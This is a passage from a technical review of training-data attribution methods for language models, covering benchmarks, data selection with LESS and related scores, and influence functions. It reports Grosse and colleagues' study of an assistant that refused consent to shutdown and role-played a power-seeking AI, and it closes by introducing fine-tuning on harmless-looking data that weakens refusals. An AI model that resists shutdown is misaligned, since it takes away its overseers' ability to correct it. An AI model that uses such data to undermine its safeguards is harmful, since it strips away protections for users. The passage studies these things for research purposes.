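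The effect of the measure shows up in *DATE-LM*. One of its tasks hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, so that some of the safe data resemble the unsafe data. The benchmark reports average precision, which is high when the top of the list contains few false alarms. Guessing would score below 0.01. For scores computed with Llama-3.1-8B, and for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies harmful content, *DATE-LM* gives these figures:

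| Method | Harmless conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Scores based on hidden states were almost perfect until refusals were added to the data, which suggests that they had mostly reflected the subject of the request. Li, Zhao and colleagues used ordinary instructions as their harmless data, so their test resembled the easier version without refusals. They also used dot products, which did worse than cosines throughout this benchmark, so normalising the gradients might have improved their results.

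Gradient methods do better when resemblance is a poor guide. In the *DATE-LM* task with falsified facts, the wrong name in the training text breaks the overlap in wording. With the small model Pythia-1B, gradient cosine's top 50 contained 49% of the relevant examples, against 38% for hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods tied at 63%. Retraining gave some support to the gradient methods. Removing the examples they flagged changed the model's false answers, and removing the 30 examples LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer.

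No method was best on every task. In a test of selecting fine-tuning data for a benchmark of exam questions, data chosen by LESS gave a score of 60.0, compared with 60.2 for randomly chosen data and 62.4 for data chosen by a weighted version of hidden-state similarity.

Sindlinger and colleagues combined labels with retraining. Besides their experiment on facts, they trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then used two-sided anchoring with a single pair, scoring training sentences for a correct sentence such as "There are few cars" and subtracting the scores for an incorrect counterpart, "There are all cars".

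Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained this construction. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple word search found them every time. Many of the other top-ranked sentences could still have helped, such as one saying that the boy hurt his knee. K-FAC did best and plain gradient similarity did worst on all four constructions, which agrees with the results on digits. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

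### Do the methods agree with one another?

If two methods measured the same thing, they would rank the training data similarly. To test whether methods agree, Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. For each combination of model and task, they applied 12 methods to 1,000 random documents. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate models that turn text into vectors, and three use word overlap.

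They measured agreement in three ways:

- Functional alignment is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same query.
- Representational alignment is high if both methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar.
- Cross-method predictability is how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher.

Agreement between families was low on all three measures, across models and tasks. Predictability was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with the separate text models. The rank correlation between gradient methods and those text models was negligible.

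The methods also detected different kinds of similarity. Word overlap often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Gradients, hidden states and one of the text models sometimes grouped refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases an assistant says what it can't do. Someone looking for examples that affect refusals might not think to check questions about dates.

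Even among gradient-based methods, influence functions and gradient similarity had almost no rank correlation, yet each predicted well which of two examples the other would score higher. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this could explain why, in earlier research, methods with very different rankings often did equally well in practice. Selecting data may only require methods to agree on which of two examples matters more.

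The problem with this explanation is that, for a single query, agreement on pairs is almost the same as agreement on the ranking. If two rankings agree on 80% of pairs, their Kendall correlation, which Schoenegger and Roth also computed, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The two measures can differ because the researchers fitted a separate predictor for each query, which can learn to reverse the order. A method that ranked documents backwards for half of the queries would have an average correlation near zero and still count as highly predictable, but a developer who trusted a reversed ranking would select the wrong data.

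Methods with different rankings can do equally well for simpler reasons, such as agreeing only at the top of the list. If two methods choose the same 50 documents out of 1,000 and put the other 950 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is only about 0.14, but they select the same data. This is unlikely to be the usual explanation, because Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and it showed weak agreement between families too.

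Two methods might instead select different examples that teach the same thing. If a pool contains many near-copies, each method can choose different copies and produce much the same model. Or the downstream test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish the methods. When *DATE-LM* compared ways of selecting pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model, average benchmark scores at the later of two stages ranged only from 49.8 for random selection to 50.6 for the best method, so almost any two rankings would look equally good on such a test.

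### Scores from a smaller model

Retraining a large model takes so much compute that researchers often calculate scores on a small model and hope that they hold for the large one. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether training data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes on ten different training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 1/175 of the compute. On some tests the small models were no more accurate than guessing, but researchers could still tell from their losses which training sets were better for the large model.

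The agreement weakened for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large model. They predicted the large model's results poorly on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but still predicted them well on the other four tests. The agreement was also less reliable for individual test questions than for averages, especially on SQuAD.

These results compare whole datasets. To test scores for individual examples, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behaviour of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the large model itself and still 0.19 with scores from a model 1,000 times smaller. This is encouraging, but even the large model's own scores were weak predictors of its behaviour. A more accurate method might lose much more accuracy when its scores are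 computed on a small model.

They also used stand-ins to select pretraining data for a language model with 760 million parameters. The selected data beat random data whatever the size of the stand-in, but the benefit began to shrink once the stand-in used about a quarter of the large model's compute.

When researchers compute scores on a stand-in for the target model, the stand-in's architecture seems to matter more than its size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considered an outsider who has the training data but not the model. Stand-ins from the target's architecture family gave scores similar to the target's, even with a different number of parameters. Stand-ins from a different family did not, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's outputs. An outsider who knows nothing about a commercial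 model's architecture therefore can't rely on this approach.

Zhang and colleagues also found that scores from untrained networks were informative. These networks have learned nothing from the data, so their scores must come from similarities between examples that the architecture responds to before training. An LDS above zero therefore doesn't prove that a method has detected what a particular model learned. The usual form of the test couldn't show that anyway, because it compares the predictions with newly trained models, not the one under investigation. This makes a stand-in easier to justify for choosing data for a future run than for explaining why an existing model misbehaves.

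## Selection experiments for skills

Scores are good enough for choosing data for a skill if training on the top-ranked examples gives a better model than training on the same number of random examples, even if the scores don't predict every retraining run. Random selection is a hard baseline to beat because it takes no compute and keeps the variety of the pool.

### The original LESS results

LESS, which ranks candidates by how closely their gradients match those of a reference set, did well on this test in 2024. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions with lettered options, TydiQA asks for short answers from a passage in one of nine languages, and BBH contains hard reasoning problems with worked solutions. These are the scores of Llama-2-7B after training on each selection, and on the full pool:

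| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Short word sequences (DSIR) | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| Hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Xia and colleagues summarise the gain over random selection as 2 to 5 points across three models, but their individual results vary more. When the same model scored the data and trained on it, the gain ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points. The largest gain, 4.8 points, came from training Mistral-7B on data that Llama-2-7B had scored.

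The selected 5% also beat the full pool in five of the nine model-benchmark combinations. But for Mistral-7B on BBH, a random 5% beat the full pool too (54.5 to 53.0), so some of this advantage may come from training less on this pool rather than from selecting good examples.

Xia and colleagues also read some of the selected examples. For a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on word overlap and hidden states picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. They concluded that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that needs the same kind of reasoning. But Pythia-14M, which is too small to solve the benchmark tasks, still selected useful data for much larger models. That result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, since a model apparently doesn't need a skill for its gradients to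 find data that helps with it.

### Larger pools and stronger baselines

Developers of chat models often train on hundreds of thousands of examples from pools of millions. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared selection methods on pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples, choosing 10,000 for each of seven benchmarks.

On the smaller pool, LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 for random selection and 42.2 for random selection with equal numbers from each source. LESS therefore also beat random selection in a new pool, but most of its gain came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges open-ended answers. Without AlpacaEval, its lead over plain random selection shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7. On programming problems, LESS did much worse than random selection (19.6 versus 27.0).

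RDS+, which compares hidden states, scored highest, at 46.4. Hidden states had done worse than random selection in the 2024 LESS paper, but that paper tested a weaker version of the method, which used only the last token's hidden state. RDS+ averages the hidden states of all tokens and gives later ones more weight.

With 5.8 million candidates to choose from, RDS+'s score rose to 50.5, while several other methods got worse. Ivison and colleagues did not have enough compute to run LESS on a pool of this size. RDS+ also takes compute, which was worth using only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, a developer would have got better results by using that compute to train on more random data.

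Other methods that use hidden states can probably do better than RDS+. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compressed hidden states to fewer dimensions before comparing them, and selected 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million. Models trained on these selections scored about 1.4 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than with RDS+, and 0.7 and 0.6 points higher than with the whole pool. RDS+ therefore did slightly worse than no selection.

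The most negative result for LESS comes from Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, a different group from the one that developed it. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, which has over a million, and from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They made five random selections for comparison. They also tried grouping similar examples and choosing from each group by length, to favour long texts. The average benchmark scores were:

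| Model and pool | Five random selections | LESS | Selection by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8 | 58.6 |

LESS did worse than the worst random selection in three of the four cases. None of the six published methods tested was significantly better than random choice, but the significance test was weak. The test appears to have pooled scores from benchmarks where the same model's scores ranged from about 30 to over 80, so a consistent gain of two points would have had little effect on the result.

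This experiment also used LESS for something it wasn't designed to do. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a generally capable model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as their reference set. With that reference set, LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of typical examples, which is not obviously useful. The result is good evidence against LESS as a general measure of quality, but little evidence about how well it chooses data for a particular skill.

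Nayak and colleagues tested particular skills, varying the score and the selection rule separately. Choosing by gradients usually beat random choice when they selected 500 or 1,000 examples, but the advantage shrank as the number rose towards 10,000, and random choice often caught up. LESS's original rule, which keeps the candidates that score highest on any part of the reference set, often did worse than taking the closest remaining candidate to each reference example in turn. Some of LESS's poor results may therefore be due to its selection rule rather than its gradients.

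The results also depended on the pool. With a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, selecting examples by hidden states or with a separate text encoder worked as well on the benchmarks as selecting them by gradients, or better.

Closeness in gradient space predicted the loss on the reference examples, but a lower loss didn't always mean better benchmark scores. When Nayak and colleagues trained on 500 examples from the tenth of the pool closest to the reference set, selecting with the text encoder gave better scores than selecting with gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

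### Length and the balance between skills

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, tested whether LESS can choose one dataset for several skills at once. They gave it equal numbers of reference examples from seven benchmarks and used it to select from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. Llama-3-8B scored 0.5 points higher with LESS than with random selection when 5% of the pool was selected, but 0.5 points lower at 10% and 15%. Mistral-7B scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher with LESS at all three sizes.

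The scores were much larger for some benchmarks than for others. MMLU had the highest average, so LESS selected more examples for MMLU than for any other benchmark, but the model did no better on it than a model trained on randomly selected examples.

Answer length explains part of this. Across six of the seven benchmarks (all but a test of following detailed instructions), the correlation between the length of the reference answers and the average score was −0.769, and MMLU, which has the shortest answers, had the highest scores. The cosine similarity that LESS uses removes only the effect of length on a gradient's size, but Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over an answer's tokens may also affect the gradient's direction. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation across individual reference examples was only −0.083.

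The proposed remedy, BIDS, first puts the scores for all reference examples on the same scale. Suppose candidates' scores for an exam question average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and their scores for a programming problem average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. One candidate scores 0.011 for the exam question, and another scores 0.003 for the programming problem. LESS would rank the first candidate higher because its raw score is larger. BIDS would rank the second higher because its score is four standard deviations above average, while the first candidate's is only half a standard deviation above.

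BIDS then adds examples one at a time, each time picking the candidate whose score on some reference example most exceeds the average score of the examples already chosen. Once the selection contains a few near-copies, more of them are less likely to be chosen. With Llama-3-8B, BIDS beat random choice by 1.2, 1.1 and 0.4 points at the three sizes. These modest gains show that the gradients contained useful information that LESS lost when combining them.

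Length also affects how much a model learns from a selection. Researchers usually compare selections with equal numbers of examples, and a selection of long examples then contains more tokens to learn from. Lee and colleagues report token counts for their experiment with long worked solutions, in which they chose 10,000 of 93,000 examples and averaged the results over eight mathematics tests:

| Selection | Tokens (millions) | Average score |
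|---|---|---|
| RSR, a method for reasoning data | 35 | 51.2 |
| Random | 60 | 55.0 |
| LESS | 71 | 57.0 |
| RDS+ | 85 | 58.2 |
| DeGMatch | 87 | 60.7 |
| Longest solutions | 142 | 58.7 |
| All 93,000 (reference model) | 561 | 58.8 |

Selecting the longest solutions beat both LESS and RDS+. Scores mostly rose with the number of tokens selected, so part of LESS's gain over random selection may come from its longer examples. DeGMatch, which removes what the candidates' gradients have in common before comparing them, is the clearest exception. It scored 2.5 points higher than RDS+ with almost the same number of tokens, so length alone can't explain the difference.

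### Separating the answer format from the task

None of these comparisons shows whether a high gradient score reflects a shared skill or a shared answer format, because the two usually occur together. For example, tests of factual knowledge often use lettered options, so a score that detected shared knowledge would select much the same examples as one that detected lettered options. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated skill from format experimentally in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*.

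They took five benchmarks that test different abilities: recalling trivia, reading a passage, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of a program. They then rewrote the questions of each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

- a judgement, given as True/False or Yes/No
- a choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- an answer in JSON, a machine-readable text format

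This produced 35 datasets, from each of which they used 64 examples. Any two datasets could share a task, a format, both or neither.

Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on each example's answer. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that a shared answer word such as "True" could not create similarity through those parameters. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of examples.

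This average needs a correction for noise. Each example's gradient combines a direction common to its dataset with variation specific to that example. This variation lowers the average cosine between two datasets, even if their common directions are identical, and lowers it more when the examples within each dataset are less similar. Kim and colleagues therefore divided the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average cosines within them. For instance, if the averages within the datasets were 0.25 and 0.16, two datasets with the same common direction would have an average cosine of only 0.2, so a measured value of 0.08 would become 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

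After this correction, datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while versions of the same benchmark in different format classes had a similarity of about 0. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither task nor format class averaged −0.001, so sharing only a task made two datasets no more similar than sharing nothing.

The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was present at the earliest pretraining checkpoints tested and remained after chat training. This may be why Pythia-14M could select useful data without being able to do the tasks, since recognising an answer format takes much less ability than solving the problem.

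In most of the experiment's formats, the answer is a single word, letter or digit, so the loss covers little besides the format. Results might differ for long worked solutions, where the answer itself contains the reasoning. The gradients of such solutions helped Lee and colleagues tell different mathematics tests apart after they removed the shared directions. The corrected cosine is also an average over whole datasets. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs contain the same question, so the average could hide a strong link between two versions of one question.

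Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected in 2024, which its developers had released. They sorted the examples by answer format with a set of rules that agreed with their own labels on 27 of 30 examples. Each benchmark's own format was over-represented in its selection:

| Benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Implied share of the selection |
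|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought (written-out reasoning) | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

One source is made up of chain-of-thought examples, but the rules matched only 6% of them. If all of them are counted as chain of thought, the figure for BBH falls to 1.7.

The last column, derived from the previous two, shows that exact format matches can't account for most of the MMLU and BBH selections. Letter answers were so rare in the pool that they remained rare in the selection. A general preference for brief answers is easier to see, since long free-form answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection.

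### What the format result leaves standing

The experiment shows that a high gradient score is not, by itself, evidence of a shared skill. The Bengali example doesn't show otherwise, because the English example that LESS chose resembled the target in format as well as in reasoning, with both asking for an answer from a passage.

Despite this result, the scores may still estimate changes in loss correctly. Suppose a model answers an exam question with a letter only 10% of the time, and when it does, it picks the right letter 40% of the time. The right letter then has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of 3.22. Teaching the model always to answer with a letter, without improving its knowledge, raises the probability to 0.4 and cuts the loss to 0.92. Improving its knowledge so that it picks the right letter 60% of the time, without changing how often it answers with a letter, raises the probability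 only to 0.06 and cuts the loss to 2.81. A score that estimates the fall in loss should therefore rank the example that teaches the format higher.

The measured gains are also real. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, and a developer who only wants a higher score may not mind why the selected data raises it. The reason matters more to someone who wants the skill to carry over to questions in another format, or who reads the top-ranked examples to find out what a model learned from them.

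Kim and colleagues trained no models, so nobody knows how much of LESS's gain comes from format. They recommend testing selection methods against baselines that control for format. One such baseline would choose random examples in the benchmark's format, with the same mix of lengths as LESS's selection. If it performed as well as LESS, format and length would be enough to explain the gain.

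## Tracing a trained model's outputs to documents

Researchers who want to know where a large model's answer came from usually can't afford to retrain the model. Instead, they choose one of its outputs, rank training documents by their estimated influence on that output, and read the highest-ranked ones. This work is observational because they don't remove the documents to see whether the answer changes.

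In 2023, Grosse and colleagues traced the outputs of four language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, to their pretraining data. They used EK-FAC, the fast approximation of the inverse curvature, to find the 512-token sequences that most raised the probability of a given answer.

They narrowed the candidates in two ways. One was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is fast, but it misses cases where the model generalised from text with different wording. The other was to score an unfiltered sample of the pretraining data. They estimated that, for most queries, a sample of about 5 million sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the word search found, and they scanned at least 10 million. This was still a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed sequences with higher scores.

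### How influence is spread

A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise of more than about 11%, were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model. None of the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence with a score above 1.

The influence was concentrated in a small share of the sequences, but that share still included many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 1% is 100,000 sequences. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's summary of the research, concludes that the model does not appear to recite individual training examples.

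The exceptions were six queries that contained famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, for which the top results always included the passage itself. The method can therefore detect plain copying, and Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of it in the chat assistant's ordinary answers.

### From shared words to shared themes

The most influential training sequences changed with the size of the model. In one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about a coalition government in Israel. For the largest model, the top results included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon the ship's computer, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

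Other queries showed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, a top sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up a lift, while one for the largest model contained a worked sum about friends. But for simple factual questions, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

Grosse and colleagues also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish, then rescored the ten English sequences that had ranked highest for each original query. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This is better evidence of abstraction than the lists, because English and Korean texts share almost no words and nobody has to judge whether the two texts are related.

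### Sensitivity to word order

The training sequences with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences for their influence on that statement.

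Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came after the description, but their influence fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the description from these reversed sentences made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not its link to the presidency. Translation showed the same effect. In one case, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With each pair reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

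The researchers suggest that a model processes the words it has read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would then change how the model reads the name, but not how it predicts the name. The experiment changes one feature at a time, so it is more informative than a list of top documents, but it tests the influence score rather than the effect of training. Influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so a model might learn to reverse facts in ways that these functions don't capture.

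### Reasoning questions and factual questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to ask whether models solve problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic (7B only), the slope between two points (both models) and linear equations (35B only).

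The researchers then searched the top 500 documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer. For the 7B model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones, compared with 30% and 0% for the 35B model. They attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as the year a particular library opened.

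The documents that ranked highly for the mathematical questions often described a method. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on another with different numbers, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, which is a familiar problem with gradient scores.

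An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, so Ruis and colleagues searched part of the 5 million documents for answers that had ranked lower. They found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but answers to only three steps across all the slope and equation questions. The contrast with factual questions is therefore most convincing for arithmetic. For slopes, answers may be missing from the top 500 only because few documents contained them.

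Ruis and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that the models retrieve answers from documents so rare that a random sample missed them. They think this unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so relevant, but they describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". They checked the scores on a smaller scale by removing high-scoring documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. They didn't run this check on the pretraining data, which their conclusions are about.

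### Word search as a rival

Facts offer a stricter test because we can check whether a document states one. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples behind a model's factual outputs. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on sentences stating facts it had failed to predict, then tested whether attribution methods could find those sentences. BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did better than methods based on gradients or hidden states, although it doesn't use the model.

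The test favoured word search in two ways. The questions used the same names as the sentences, and the model may have already partly learned some of the facts, in which case training on the sentences changed it little. The researchers therefore made a second dataset about invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, the attribution methods were much more competitive with word search.

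In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a whole pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text (160 billion tokens) and traced 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity after correcting for curvature. The correction also reduces the influence of features the test questions share, such as their template.

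One measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, averaged over all the facts. It would be 0.5 if that passage always came second. The other measure is how much the probability of the right answer rises after one extra training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
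|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Separate text encoder (Gecko) | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Word search was twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model. Imperfect searching can't explain this, because the difference remained in a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences that were labelled with the facts they state. There, a training step on a sentence labelled with the fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

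Someone who only wants to know where a statement appears may be better off with a search engine than an influence method. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data of several trillion tokens in real time. No influence method had reached that scale. But a match shows only that the words were in the data, not that they affected the output.

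### Why the gap may be a finding

TrackStar's lower score is an error if the goal is to find the passage that states a fact, but if the goal is to find what changes the model's answer, the gap may show how models come to give right answers. For instance, the 8B model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A model that has learned to associate such names with Ethiopia can guess the capital without having read about the man's death. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

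Retraining provides some support for this. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Dai and others examined 15 grammatical rules. Many of the influential sentences didn't contain the construction in question, yet removing these indirect examples lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

Another explanation for the gap is that a model learns little from one more statement of a fact it already knows well, even if it originally learned the fact from such statements. Because the test starts from the finished model, it can't distinguish a passage that never affected the model from one the model has already learned from. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why, for the most common facts, fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Both explanations are probably right for some facts.

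TrackStar's errors also account for some of the gap. Its top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. For a question about the language of a publication, it retrieved a page that repeated "only available in English" many times. Chang and colleagues suspect that many weak similarities in long, repetitive passages add up to a high score.

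As models grew and trained on more text, more of the influential passages stated the fact, and the gap narrowed. Tracing was also useful when the model seemed to be wrong. For 28.5% of 1,592 answers marked as incorrect, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers turned out to be acceptable. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor", when the expected answer was "comedian".

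### Working backwards from a generated text

Fact tracing works on short answers with known sources. A paragraph that a model makes up has no single correct source, and its style may matter as much as its content. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such texts, called DABGO. It reverses the usual approach by estimating how training on the generated text would change the model's loss on each training example.

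The two questions have the same answer to a first approximation, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. DABGO therefore makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the generated text more probable and the other to make it less probable. An example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies, so scoring needs no gradients for individual training examples.

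Using two opposite updates removes a source of error. Suppose an example's loss is 3 + 0.2*s* + 5*s*², where *s* is the distance moved along the update. The term 0.2*s* is the link with the query, and 5*s*² is a rise in loss that happens in either direction. At *s* = 0.1 the loss is 3.07, a rise of 0.07, of which only 0.02 reflects the link. At *s* = −0.1 the loss is 3.03. Subtracting this from 3.07 cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.04, twice the effect of the link. This probably helps to explain why two updates worked better than one. One training step on the top three examples changed the probability of the generated text by 101% with both updates, 83% with only the update away from the text, and 23% with only the update towards it.

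Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. These are the changes in the text's probability after one step on the top ten examples:

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| Word search (BM25) | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

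TrackStar had the largest effect in Chang and colleagues' test but barely beat random choice in Berdoz and colleagues' test. The latter left out TrackStar's correction for what the queries have in common, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result, since plain gradient cosine did well in the earlier test. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the models and the kind of output.

Both DABGO's score and this measure ignore the direction of the change, so an example that makes the text less probable counts as much as one that makes it more probable, which is a drawback when looking for the cause of a bad answer. The researchers retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, and the loss on the generated text rose most when they removed the examples DABGO ranked highest. Retraining is the right kind of test, but this one covered only four texts. DABGO also needs two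 passes over the whole training set for each query, which is impractical for a large model.

### Reading the top of a list

A list of top-ranked documents can look convincing even if the score measures only topic. If one in 10,000 documents discusses AI systems that resist being shut down, a sample of 10 million contains about 1,000 of them, and any score that depends on topic can fill the top ten with relevant documents. A word search would produce a similar list. Ten relevant results show that the score isn't random, but not that those documents caused the model's answer.

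Published lists may also look better than the raw rankings. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, and say it is unclear whether such sequences are errors or real effects. They also note that some of their examples ranked second, third or fourth. They asked paid workers to summarise the top sequences for seven queries and explain how each related to its query. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but people who are asked to explain a connection tend to find one. A stronger test would have mixed in random passages without telling the workers.

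The choice of queries adds to the problem. Grosse and colleagues picked theirs by hand, and Ruis and colleagues could handle only about 80 per model because all the query gradients had to fit in memory. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make.

Ranking training sequences by influence can also bias readers towards simple explanations. When an assistant role-played a power-seeking AI, the most influential training sequences for the largest model were mostly articles about the dangers of AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was imitating such texts and not planning. But they acknowledge that an ability to plan could come from so many examples that none would rank highly, in which case the list would still show the articles.

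Researchers hope to use influence scores to explain harmful or biased answers. If a model denies a documented atrocity, for example, the top-ranked documents might be state propaganda or euphemistic news reports. These may have led to the denial, or they may rank highly only because they are about the same event. If nothing relevant ranks highly, the model may have made up its account for lack of data, or the search may have missed the source. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train a model without the suspect documents and ask it the same question.

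## Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on 100 examples takes far less compute than pretraining one, so researchers can choose the examples by a score, fine-tune the model on them and count how many harmful requests it then answers.

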